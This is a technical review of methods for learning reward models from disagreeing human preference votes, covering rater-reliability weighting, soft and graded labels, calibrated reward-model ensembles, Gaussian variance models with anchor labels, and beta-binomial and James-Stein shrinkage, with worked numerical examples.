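HelpSteer2 raises a similar doubt because it doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated the first annotation listed for each pair as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on, which gave them six "raters" although about a thousand people supplied the votes. They defend this by showing that the six positions differ systematically in how high and how variable their scores are. But each position's reliability is an average over many people, so it doesn't show which individuals were careless.

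RGPO also changes which pairs the policy trains on, because it drops the pairs it counts as ties. It dropped 29% of pairs on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, compared with about 12% under equal weighting. Huang and colleagues tested whether dropping doubtful pairs was enough on its own. They removed the pairs on which MultiPref's raters had reported the least confidence, which raised Llama 3's win rate by only half a point, compared with almost three points for RGPO. But confidence is a different criterion from disagreement, so a better test would drop the same number of closely split pairs without estimating anyone's reliability.

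### Reliability from five votes

A rater's reliability is hard to estimate from only a few votes. If a rater judges five pairs with known answers and gets three right, the estimated accuracy is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. About 8% of raters with a true accuracy of 60% would get all five right, and about 8% of those with a true accuracy of 90% would get three or fewer right. A perfect record creates the same problem for a rater as for Pair A, because an estimated accuracy of 100% gives the rater infinite weight.

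The margin of error shrinks slowly as a rater casts more votes. For a rater who is right 70% of the time, it is about 21 percentage points with 19 votes, the average per rater in HelpSteer3, and 7 points with 184, the average in MultiPref. These figures assume that the right answers are known, and having to estimate those too adds uncertainty. A full Dawid-Skene table is even harder to estimate. If one pair in eight is truly a tie, a rater with 19 votes has judged only two or three ties, yet accuracy on ties makes up a third of the reliability score in RGPO. Huang and colleagues found this problem in MultiPref, where the raters with very low estimated reliability were mainly those who had labelled few pairs.

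Defenders can steady the estimates, for example by placing a prior on rater accuracy, which keeps a new rater's estimate near the average until more votes arrive. RE-PO's gradual updates have a similar effect at first. Each time a rater appears in a training batch, RE-PO moves its estimate of the rater's reliability a tenth of the way towards the latest evidence, so after five such batches the initial value of 0.9 still has 59% of the weight. As training continues, however, RE-PO reuses the same few votes and the initial value counts for less and less.

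Another option is to pool information across raters. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict a rater's "rationality" from characteristics such as age, education and experience with language models. This value multiplies the margin, like the trust value in Hosseini and colleagues' formula. The fitting procedure alternates between adjusting the reward scores and adjusting rationality, holding the other fixed each time. On 42,306 pairs from PRISM, the method needs only a few dozen coefficients for up to 1,500 people, but it gives everyone with the same characteristics the same rationality.

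### Error or a different preference

Estimating reliability from agreement works only if raters who disagree are wrong. But Zhang and colleagues found that outright errors in a response explained only a small share of disagreements. Many other disagreements may reflect different preferences, and a consistent minority preference can look just like rater error.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer detailed answers, 20% prefer brief ones, and everyone correctly recognises factual mistakes. Half of the pairs differ only in length and the other half only in factual accuracy. A rater who prefers brief answers then agrees with the majority on half of the pairs. A method that estimates one accuracy per rater gives this person a weight of zero, so it ignores their correct factual votes as well as their votes on length. If three-quarters of the pairs differed only in length, the estimated accuracy would be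 25% and the weight −1.10, so the method would count their correct factual votes as evidence for the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues estimate higher rationality for raters aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, with a coefficient of 0.28, and for raters in the United States, with 0.16. Raters who were unsure whether they had used a language model directly have a coefficient of −0.08. Liu and colleagues treat these differences as evidence of how reliable the raters are. But a lower estimate only means that a group's votes fit the shared reward less well, which could result from carelessness or from different preferences. A group that supplies many of the votes also has more influence on the shared reward, so it can appear more rational.

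The confidence intervals around these coefficients are very narrow (0.277 to 0.289 for the 55-to-64 group), but they rest on the assumption that all observations are independent. In PRISM, each person contributed about 28 pairs on average, and several pairs could come from the same prompt, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Huang and colleagues reply that their estimated preference only summarises conflicting votes and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. That describes the estimate reasonably well, but RGPO still trains on a single winner for each pair. A more practical reply is to let reliability vary. Gupta and Narayanan developed a version in which a rater's error rate depends on the pair, and Hosseini and colleagues propose context-dependent trust as future work. In the example, estimating reliability separately for factual pairs would restore the minority's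 factual votes. Their votes on length would still count as errors, and each estimate would rest on fewer votes.

Asking raters the same question twice separates carelessness from dissent more directly. A rater who always prefers brief answers passes this test, while one who clicks at random does not. Because the test only measures consistency, it can't detect a stable bad habit, such as rewarding length without reading the response. It also requires extra votes, which makes the method less appealing.

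### When the same votes fit two explanations

Even unlimited votes may not identify which users are reliable. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) study votes from ordinary chatbot users who compare answers from two different models. In one of their examples, a fully attentive user has a 60% chance of preferring model A's answer. In another, model A's answer is always better, but the user is attentive only 20% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Model A then wins 20% of the votes through attention and half of the remaining 80% by chance, for the same total of 60%. The win rate alone therefore can't distinguish the two users, however many votes they cast.

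Raters' reliability is easier to estimate when they judge some of the same pairs. Hosseini and colleagues prove that their formula determines the scores and trust values, apart from their scale, direction and starting point, under two conditions. First, the comparisons must connect all the items in one network. Second, the raters must also form one connected network, in which two raters are linked if they judged the same pair and its items have different true scores. PRISM has no such overlap, and neither did Hosseini and colleagues' robot experiments, in which each rater judged separate pairs. Training succeeded in those experiments because all raters' votes shaped the same reward network, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

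Even with complete overlap, the votes don't determine the direction of the scores. Reversing every score and every trust value leaves the probability of each vote unchanged, so the data fit equally well if the reliable raters are treated as the reversed ones. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in every rater and all scores at zero, so that the larger group of raters sets the direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, the method always found the correct direction, but it never did with one reliable rater and three reversed ones. Starting from large random scores reduced the success rate with three reliable raters to 36%.

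RE-PO relies on a similar assumption. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers each rater's true reliability if the policy already predicts preferences perfectly. In a test with a small language model, they treated GPT-4o's preferences as the truth and simulated raters by adding errors to copies of those labels. The estimates closely followed the true error rates, but the errors were random and each simulated rater had labelled a whole dataset. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

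Outside information can settle questions that the votes alone cannot. Cai and Li suggest assuming a limit on how much better one model can be, or asking experts to label a few dozen comparisons to measure the difference. They also draw the two answers from models of unequal strength. If the models were equally good, attentive and random users would both choose each model half the time, but when one is stronger, attentive users choose it more often. They therefore measure attentiveness by how often a user chooses the stronger model, so a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would appear inattentive.

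## The case for keeping disagreement as a probability

Methods that estimate rater reliability treat a dissenting vote as evidence against the rater who cast it. Other researchers treat it as evidence of how preferences vary in the population, so they train reward models to predict how votes split. If 30% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, the model should give the longer one a 70% chance of winning. A model that gives it 99% picks the same winner but underestimates the disagreement.

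### The loss for a split vote

Suppose k of n raters prefer the first response, and the reward model predicts a probability P that a rater will prefer it. If the votes are independent draws from one population, their log-probability is k · log P + (n − k) · log(1 − P), apart from a constant. Dividing by −n gives the log-loss with a soft label of c = k/n. Minimising this loss is therefore the same as fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the votes by maximum likelihood, as Halpern and colleagues note.

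The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is P − c, the predicted probability minus the vote share. Training therefore raises the margin when P is below c and lowers it when P is above c. If two of three raters prefer the first response, the loss is lowest when P = 2/3. The odds are then 2 to 1, so the best margin is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss at that margin is still 0.64 because the votes are split.

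A majority label for the same pair keeps pushing the reward margin up, however large the margin gets. At a margin of 3, it still pushes up slightly, while the soft label pushes down about six times as hard.

### Counting pairs or counting votes

The soft label is two-thirds whether two of three raters or 200 of 300 prefer the first response, but 300 votes provide much stronger evidence. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true share who prefer that response is 61% to 72% with 300 votes, compared with 9% to 99% with three.

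The usual loss does not reflect this difference. Fang and colleagues, for example, average the soft-label loss over pairs, so the two pairs, which have the same target, also have the same influence on training. A developer could instead sum the loss over votes, which multiplies each pair's term by its number of votes, so the pair with 300 votes would count a hundred times as much as the pair with three.

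Averaging over pairs and adding up votes give the same best margin for a pair fitted on its own, such as ln 2 for a two-to-one split. The results differ when the network cannot tell pairs apart and has to compromise between them. Suppose three raters all prefer the concise response in one pair, while 300 raters split 150–150 over a similar pair. Averaging over pairs gives a shared target of 75% for the concise response and a margin of 1.10. Adding up votes gives a target of 153/303, or 50.5%, and a margin of 0.02.

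Adding up votes assumes that the two pairs have the same true share, so their observed shares differ only by chance and every vote is equally informative. Averaging over pairs assumes either that the observed shares are about equally trustworthy or that each pair should count equally however many people judged it. Averaging stops one heavily surveyed pair from dominating, but it gives a pair with only three votes more weight than its evidence justifies.

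The best weighting usually lies between counting every pair equally and counting every vote equally. If the true shares of similar pairs vary with a standard deviation of d, a share observed from n votes has a variance of d² + p(1 − p)/n around the group's average share p. The most precise average weights each pair by the inverse of this variance. With an average share of two-thirds and a d of 10 percentage points, a pair with 300 votes should count about eight times as much as a pair with three.

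The choice makes little difference in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where the number of votes per pair varies little or not at all. It would matter if a developer added a few pairs with hundreds of votes to ordinary training data.

### Graded answers

A single rater can also supply a soft label by giving a graded answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that developers often collect such answers and then discard the detail. Meta's raters for Llama 3 chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "marginally better". According to the paper, Meta then treated the top two grades as equal and dropped pairs that received either of the other two.

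Ordinal feedback instead assigns each grade a number between 0 and 1. On a five-point scale, "slightly better" might be 0.75 and a tie 0.5. Training uses this number as c in the soft-label loss. The method assumes that the average of these numbers across raters equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. They compare the averaging assumption to a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

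Under this assumption, they prove that graded labels leave a model no more room to fit noise than binary labels do. This holds because a developer could turn a graded label into a binary one by flipping a weighted coin. For example, replacing 0.75 with 1 three times out of four, and with 0 otherwise, keeps the average the same but adds noise.

If 80% of people prefer the first response, a binary vote has a variance of 0.16. If raters can also choose a tie, counted as 0.5, and 60% choose the first response while 40% choose a tie, the average label is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. Each label is then as precise as about 2.7 binary votes. However, the average would also be 0.8 if 80% of raters chose the first response and 20% chose the second, and the tie option would then add nothing. The gain depends on raters having some idea of how other people would vote.

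Real raters may use "slightly better" to describe the strength of their own preference. If every rater slightly prefers the first response, the average label is 0.75, even though all of them prefer it. The average is also 0.75 if three-quarters of raters strongly prefer the first response and the rest strongly prefer the second, so mild agreement and sharp division get the same label.

Liu and colleagues simulated labels that satisfied their assumption instead of testing it on human raters. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to calculate the "true" probabilities for a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs, and used these to draw the labels. They then measured how often smaller reward models chose the better response on RewardBench, a benchmark with known answers. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with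 five. Training directly on the large model's probabilities gave 81.9%. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, accuracy differed by less than a percentage point.

They also varied the share of ties in 32,768 training pairs. Making a quarter of the pairs ties, rather than none, barely changed the Llama model's RewardBench accuracy but cut its log-loss against the large model's probabilities from 1.04 to 0.33. The network learns from ties where the margin should be near zero, and developers lose that information when they discard ties. More ties did not consistently improve accuracy, and training on ties alone made both models useless.

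In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues combine graded answers from several raters into one soft label for DPO, counting "clearly better" as 0.9 and a tie as 0.5. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 MultiPref pairs with high agreement. With the soft labels, the model chose the majority's response 90.0% of the time, compared with 79.5% after DPO on majority labels. Two versions of label smoothing reached 74.0% and 71.0%.

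Some of this difference may be noise. *FGD-Align* represents each answer as a range, such as 0.8 to 1.0, and a version that used only the midpoints scored 85.5%. All the ranges have the same width, so under the published formulas both versions should produce the same labels.

The method also gives dissenters less weight than a plain vote share would. With the published settings, one rater who disagrees with three others gets about 7% of the total weight instead of 25%. For pairs with high disagreement, Pan and colleagues score predictions by how close they are to 50%, although the prediction for a 70–30 split should be 70%. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would get a perfect score of 1. Qwen scored 0.920 before training and 0.921 after training with *FGD-Align*.

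### Several reward models instead of one

A reward model can predict a split among labelers correctly and still produce a policy that almost never gives the response the minority prefers. Under the usual objective, which has a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by e^(m/β), where m is the difference in their rewards. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and m is 0.85, which corresponds to a 70–30 split, the policy gives the majority's response 70% of the time when β is 1 and 99.98% of the time when β is 0.1.

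Halpern and colleagues train several reward models and a separate policy for each. Each model picks one winner per pair, so disagreement among people appears as differences between the models. They call the group pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of models that pick a response equals the share of people who prefer it. If people split 70–30, seven of ten equally weighted models would pick the majority's response. A developer could show users answers from several policies, let them choose a policy, or choose one at random with probability proportional to its weight.

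In principle, a small group can be enough. If every person's preferences correspond to some reward function, we could draw k people at random and use their functions as the group. The expected squared gap between the group's share and the population's share, p, is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the typical gap is no more than 10 percentage points. But developers don't know anyone's complete reward function, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated group is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

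The practical method builds the group one model at a time. It trains the first model on soft labels with squared error. It trains each further model on the gap between the observed vote shares and the current group's predictions, then recalculates all the weights. The experiments covered groups of up to eight models, all based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. With only two to four models, the group's error on held-out prompts was lower than any single model that always picks a winner could achieve. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

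That comparison favours the group. A model that can predict only 0% or 100% has a squared error of at least 0.09 on a 70–30 pair. A single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels could predict 70% and have no error, but the main comparison does not include one. The results therefore support using the group to obtain several policies, but provide little evidence about whether it predicts splits better than one model.

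Vote shares also cannot show which preferences go together. Suppose half of the raters prefer brief answers and half prefer formal ones. These could be the same half or opposite halves. If the answers in each pair differ in only one of these qualities, the vote shares are the same either way. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any group that matches the shares. A user might therefore find that every available policy reflects a combination of tastes that few real people have.

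The models in each group ranked responses quite differently, but this doesn't show that they represent real viewpoints. Each later model learns from gaps that are partly due to chance, since each pair has so few votes.

A calibrated group might also contain a model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such models with limited loss of calibration, but the proof offers little protection in a dataset as divided as MultiPref. A model is extreme if its rate of disagreement with raters is more than β times that of the best possible model, plus an allowance. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) In MultiPref, even a model that always sides with the majority disagrees with about 37% of votes. If β is 3, the limit is above 100%, so no model can be extreme. If β is 2, the theorem doesn't rule out every model in the group being extreme.

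### Predicting a mean and a variance

Another approach keeps one reward model but has it predict a range of scores for each response. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced this idea in 2024 as distributional preference learning, to account for hidden context, meaning influences on votes that are missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. Fang and colleagues list two versions. A categorical model predicts the probability of each of several score levels, so it can represent two camps of raters as two peaks. A mean-variance model is simpler and represents the same division as one wide spread.

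The usual mean-variance model is Gaussian and goes back to work by Louis Thurstone in 1927. It treats the value that people assign to a response as normally distributed, with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance that someone prefers the first response is

P = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. If 63% of people prefer the first response, the margin is 0.53, whatever the reason for the split. A Gaussian model can represent two different reasons. The responses may be nearly equal in value, with means 0.23 apart and standard deviations of 0.5. Or the second response may divide people sharply, with a mean 1 point lower and a standard deviation of 3, while the first keeps its standard deviation of 0.5. Both descriptions give 63%, so we cannot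 determine from the votes on this pair which one is correct.

Comparisons with other responses can narrow the possibilities but cannot determine the scale, even with unlimited votes. If we multiply every mean and standard deviation by 10, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold, and every predicted probability stays the same. The scale could even differ from one prompt to another, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance.

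An unknown scale doesn't change which response to a prompt scores highest, even if a developer subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation from each mean. It does affect PPO training, because a larger scale makes the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward.

### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues determine the scale by adding labels for single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no anchor labels, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold τ₁ and above a high threshold τ₂. Under the Gaussian model, the chance of exceeding a threshold is Φ((r − τ)/s). One threshold gives one equation for the two unknowns, r and s. Two thresholds give two equations, with the solution

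s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁,

where z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two chances.

For example, let the thresholds be −1 and 1. If a response has a 93.3% chance of exceeding the lower threshold and a 69.1% chance of exceeding the higher, then z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is 0.5. The standard deviation is 2/1 = 2 and the mean is −1 + 2 · 1.5 = 2. A second response with chances of 99.9% and 84.1% has the same mean, but z₁ and z₂ are 3 and 1, so its standard deviation is 2/2 = 1. The thresholds set the unit of measurement, since doubling both would double every mean and standard deviation.

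In practice, each response has only one pair of anchor labels, so the network has to learn these chances from similar responses. Fang and colleagues add an anchor-label loss, weighted at 0.1, to the soft-label loss on pairs.

The proof assumes that the anchor labels reflect the same spread of opinion as the votes. In a simulation where this was true, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. For real responses, however, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from other AI models, using a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and two DeepSeek language models as judges. They set the thresholds so that a quarter of responses fell below the lower one and a quarter above the higher one.

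Each judge gave a response a single score, so a judge's labels contain no disagreement between people. The standard deviations may therefore partly measure how hard it is to predict the judge's verdict. Fang and colleagues show that anchors weaken the correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations. To show that the standard deviations track human disagreement, Fang and colleagues would have to compare them with how real votes split on held-out pairs.

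### Variance or outside supervision

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench and PPE-P, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. They measured accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The table shows accuracy, followed by the Brier score, for reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

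| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench | Trained on MultiPref: PPE-P | Trained on HelpSteer2: RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer2: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 69.0%; 0.244 | 59.9%; 0.275 | 85.1%; 0.141 | 60.0%; 0.235 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6%; 0.203 | 60.4%; 0.234 | 87.1%; 0.130 | 60.4%; 0.248 |
| Gaussian, soft labels | 78.3%; 0.178 | 60.9%; 0.233 | 88.2%; 0.119 | 60.4%; 0.247 |
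| Gaussian with Skywork anchors | 82.9%; 0.151 | 61.3%; 0.228 | 88.0%; 0.129 | 61.5%; 0.230 |
| Gaussian with DeepSeek-Pro anchors | 80.7%; 0.164 | 60.5%; 0.232 | 88.8%; 0.117 | 61.8%; 0.234 |
| Gaussian with DeepSeek-Flash anchors | 83.1%; 0.158 | 61.0%; 0.230 | 87.6%; 0.132 | 61.3%; 0.229 |

Soft labels improved the predicted probabilities more reliably than accuracy in picking the preferred response. In twelve comparisons with majority labels, including those for a model with 1 billion parameters on all four datasets, soft labels gave a lower Brier score in ten, once by only 0.0001, but higher accuracy in six. With the small model trained on MultiPref, RewardBench accuracy was 44.7% with soft labels and 58.6% with majority labels.

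These tests may miss part of the benefit of soft labels. Fang and colleagues removed evenly split pairs, the clearest examples of disagreement, from the training data. Both benchmarks record only one winner per pair, so they do not directly test whether a model can predict a split. If annotators split 70–30 on a pair, a model that correctly predicts 70% would still have an average Brier score of 0.21 rather than 0 when scored against single votes.

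Compared with soft labels alone, predicting a variance without anchors raised the larger model's RewardBench accuracy by 5.7 points after training on MultiPref and 1.1 points after training on HelpSteer2. The smaller model gained 3.4 points with MultiPref but lost between 0.7 and 3.5 points with the other three datasets.

Anchors brought larger gains, especially for the smaller model. On the three datasets with human votes, they raised the smaller model's RewardBench accuracy by 4 to 19 points over the plain Gaussian model. The larger model gained 2.4 to 4.8 points on MultiPref, and its accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.6 points on HelpSteer2.

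Fixing the scale cannot explain these gains on its own. Two Gaussian models that differ only in scale predict the same probability for every pair, so they have the same accuracy and Brier score. Anchors may make training more stable, but they also add information from capable judges. On RewardBench, the Skywork judge alone reaches 93.1%, DeepSeek-Pro 86.1% and DeepSeek-Flash 81.7%. With the smaller reward model, Skywork anchors gave the best RewardBench accuracy on three datasets and tied for best on the fourth.

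The anchored models did more than reproduce their judges' labels. With anchors from DeepSeek-Flash, the larger model scored 83.1% and 87.6% on RewardBench, while the judge scored 81.7%. But human votes and a judge's labels could complement each other even if the reward model predicted no variance. On HelpSteer2, the larger model reached 87.1% with soft labels alone, and anchors from the same judge added only half a point.

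Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a Bradley-Terry model the same anchor labels. The model would treat σ(r − τ) as the probability that a response exceeds a threshold, and its training would add the same kind of anchor loss. Fang and colleagues compare four approaches, but none includes this model. If it improved as much as the anchored Gaussian model, the extra supervision would explain the gain. Extra supervision currently seems the more likely explanation for most of the gain, because adding variance alone helped so little in the smaller model. The anchored models also did better in policy training, but those runs did not include an anchored Bradley-Terry model either.

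A second experiment could use anchor labels from people. HelpSteer2 contains several raters' helpfulness scores for each response, although NVIDIA's filtering removed some of the disagreement. Anchors built from the unfiltered scores would reflect the differences of opinion that the variance is supposed to measure.

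## The case for shrinking small samples towards a common estimate

Soft labels don't help with pair A. Both of its raters chose the first response, so its vote share is 100% and its best margin is still infinite. Defenders of shrinkage argue that two votes are too few to rely on alone, and that the rest of the dataset shows which shares are plausible. They therefore mix each pair's own votes with a common estimate, which counts for more when the pair has fewer votes. The same approach works for raters and topics.

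### Adding imaginary votes

Let p be the share of all raters who would prefer the first response. Before anyone votes, a beta distribution can describe how plausible each value of p is. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Under Beta(1,1), every share is equally plausible, while under Beta(2,2), shares near one half are more plausible.

If k of n raters then choose the first response, the probability of their votes is proportional to p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying this by the prior density simply adds the exponents, so the result is another beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its mean is

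estimated share = (k + a) / (n + a + b).

The prior has the same effect as adding a + b imaginary votes, a of them for the first response. The table shows the running example under two priors, with the matching margins in brackets.

| Estimate | Pair A, 2 of 2 votes | Pair B, 70 of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 1.00 (infinite) | 0.70 (0.85) |
| Beta(1,1) prior | 0.75 (1.10) | 0.70 (0.83) |
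| Beta(2,2) prior | 0.667 (0.69) | 0.692 (0.81) |

Both priors make pair A's margin finite, but only Beta(2,2) ranks the better-supported pair higher. The order switches when a and b are both about 1.6, or a little over three imaginary votes in total.

Researchers often use a Beta(1,1) prior by convention. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, uses it to turn the votes of three to six annotators into soft labels. Three unanimous votes give a label of 0.80, and six give 0.875. The ranking of pairs A and B, however, depends on the choice of prior.

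### Letting the data set the strength

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the whole dataset. For response pairs, one number is enough. Which response comes first is arbitrary, so the prior should be symmetric, Beta(c, c), and only c is unknown. Two raters agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over Beta(c, c), this comes to (c + 1)/(2c + 1). If two raters agree on a fraction g of the pairs, then

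c = (1 − g) / (2g − 1).

If raters agree on 67% of pairs, c is 1 and pair A stays ahead. If they agree on 60%, c is 2 and pair B moves ahead. The order switches at about 62% agreement. When raters often disagree, lopsided shares must be rare, so two matching votes are more likely to be a coincidence.

Estimating c requires many pairs with at least two votes. With 60% agreement on 300 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 1.1 to 5.1, which includes the switching point. With 10,000 pairs, it runs from 1.8 to 2.3. A dataset with one vote per pair can't be used to estimate c, because half of the votes are expected to go to the first response whatever the value of c.

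Some methods estimate only part of the prior from the data. *DIAG* (2026), which generates preference data for mathematics, estimates how often questions on a topic produce a usable preference pair. If C of the topic's N questions have produced one, the estimate is (C + κp̄)/(N + κ), where p̄ is the rate over all topics. *DIAG* estimates p̄ from the data, but κ, the number of imaginary questions the prior adds, is a separate setting.

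### The rule for averages of any kind

A similar formula covers quantities other than vote shares. Suppose a developer estimates a value for each of many topics. For one topic, y is the estimate from its own data and V is the sampling variance of y. Across topics, the true values have an average of M and a variance of T. The developer wants the weight w for which w · y + (1 − w) · M comes closest to the topic's true value. The expected squared error is

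w² · V + (1 − w)² · T.

The first term is the noise that remains from the topic's own data, and the second is the error from treating the topic as average. Setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives

w = T / (T + V).

The error is then w · V, compared with V for the topic's own data alone. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter by Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie, shows that this estimate is also the Bayesian one if the true values and the sampling errors are both normally distributed. The beta-binomial estimate follows the same rule. It gives the observed share a weight of n/(n + a + b), which equals T/(T + V) if V is the average sampling variance under the prior.

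T is unknown, but the spread of the estimates reveals it. Their variance across topics is the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so the method of moments estimates T as

T = variance of the estimates − average V,

or zero if the difference is negative.

For example, suppose 60% of votes go to the more detailed response on average, each topic has 30 votes, and the topics' observed shares have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The observed variance is 0.0144 and V is 0.6 · 0.4/30 = 0.008, so T is 0.0064, which is a true standard deviation of 8 points. A topic with an observed share of 80% gets a weight of 0.44 and an estimate of 69%. The estimate would be 62% if that topic had 5 votes and 78% if it had 300.

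*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that a share's sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n whether each rater has a fixed preference or wavers, provided that the raters are independent draws from the population. Since p is unknown, the example uses the average share in its place. Using pair A's observed share would give 1 · 0/2 = 0, so the pair would appear to have no sampling error and would get a weight of 1.

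The rule doesn't require equal sample sizes. In a 1982 lecture to the American Statistical Association, Carl Morris gave each group its own V, which he treated as known for simplicity. Raj applies the same rule to raters in PEBS. It fits a line from reward scores to each person's ratings, then shrinks the line's slope and offset towards the population's. On PRISM, estimates of T from a more elaborate method differed from the method-of-moments estimates by 3.5% for slopes and 11.1% for offsets. Errors of that size in T barely change the result, because the expected error changes little when the weight is slightly off its best value.

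### What James and Stein proved

The rule above assumes that the true values have a known spread around a common average. A famous theorem removes that assumption. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), considered d unknown quantities, each measured once with an independent, normally distributed error of variance 1. Using the measurements as they stand gives a total expected squared error of d. James and Stein instead multiplied every measurement by

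1 − (d − 2) / (sum of the squared measurements).

With three or more quantities, shrinking this way gives a lower total error than the plain measurements, whatever the true values are. For ten quantities that are all truly zero, the total error is 2 instead of 10. It rises towards 10 as the true values move away from zero, but never reaches it. With one or two quantities, no method can do at least as well as the plain measurements for all true values and better for some.

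The measurements can shrink towards any value chosen in advance, not just zero, or towards their own average if there are at least four of them. The quantities don't have to be related, although the gain is small if they lie far apart. Vote shares don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because their errors are neither normal nor equal in size, but Efron and Hastie note that the method often works well anyway.

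Their example uses the batting averages of 18 baseball players in 1970. They predicted each player's average for the rest of the season from his first 90 attempts, half of which were simulated. Shrinking the early averages towards the group's mean cut the total squared error from 0.0425 to 0.0218.

The theorem applies to the total error across players, so shrinkage can still increase the error for an individual player. When Efron and Hastie simulated the early season 1,000 times, shrinkage gave larger errors for four of the 18 players, the two best and the two worst. Roberto Clemente, the best, had a true average of 0.346. All 1,000 of his shrunken estimates were too low, and his typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077 with shrinkage.

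Shrinkage increases the expected error for topics far enough from the average. If a topic's true value is a distance D from the average, its expected squared error with shrinkage is w² · V + (1 − w)² · D². This exceeds V, the error without shrinkage, when D is greater than √(2T + V). In the example with 30 votes per topic, this limit is about 14 percentage points. If the true shares are normally distributed, roughly 7% of topics lie beyond it.

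A developer can limit the damage by capping how far any estimate moves. Efron and Hastie describe a version that limits each shift to one standard deviation of the estimate's sampling error. With this cap, Clemente's typical error fell to 0.056. The total error across the 18 players was also lower in this example, at about 0.020 with the cap and 0.024 without it.

*Shrinking the Variance* (2025) adapts this kind of shrinkage to training language models as well. In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, it makes the baseline subtracted from each reward less noisy.

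### Weight penalties

Many developers already shrink their reward models, without calling it shrinkage, by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. For a pair fitted on its own, such a penalty works much like a prior. If we add m²/2 to the log-loss summed over votes, the margin m that minimises the total satisfies k − nP = m. Pair A's predicted share is then 66% and pair B's is 69%, almost the same as with a Beta(2,2) prior.

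This works only if the loss is summed over votes. If the loss for each pair is averaged over its votes, as with ordinary soft labels, the penalty acts as strongly on a hundred votes as on two. With a penalty of m²/4, which leaves pair A at 66%, pair B falls to 57%. That is further from its observed share than when votes are summed, and it puts pair B below pair A again, even though pair B has more evidence.

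In a reward model, the penalty applies to the weights that all pairs share rather than to each pair's margin. Efron and Hastie explain the effect for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero for every coefficient. If the features are uncorrelated, the penalty multiplies each coefficient by s/(s + λ), which has the same form as n/(n + a + b), where s measures how much data bears on that feature.

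A weight penalty therefore shrinks a feature's effect more when fewer pairs support it. Suppose one feature marks a direct answer and appears in thousands of pairs, while another marks correct Bash syntax and matters in only a few dozen. The first keeps nearly all of its effect, while the second loses much of it. A new pair with two votes gets a large margin only if well-supported features justify it. This is only roughly true in a deep network, where features overlap and change during training. There is also no foolproof way to choose the penalty's strength, λ.

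### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces hard labels of 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. With an ε of 0.1, pairs A and B both get a target of 0.9 and a best margin of 2.20. The margins are now finite, but two votes still count as much as a hundred. Smoothing soft labels doesn't correct this either, because it moves every label the same fraction of the way towards one half. Pair A's label becomes 0.90 and pair B's 0.66, so pair A's is still higher.

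Beta-binomial shrinkage is label smoothing with an ε that depends on the number of votes. For a pair with n unanimous votes, ε is c/(n + 2c). With c = 1, ε is 0.33 for one vote, 0.25 for two, 0.08 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred.

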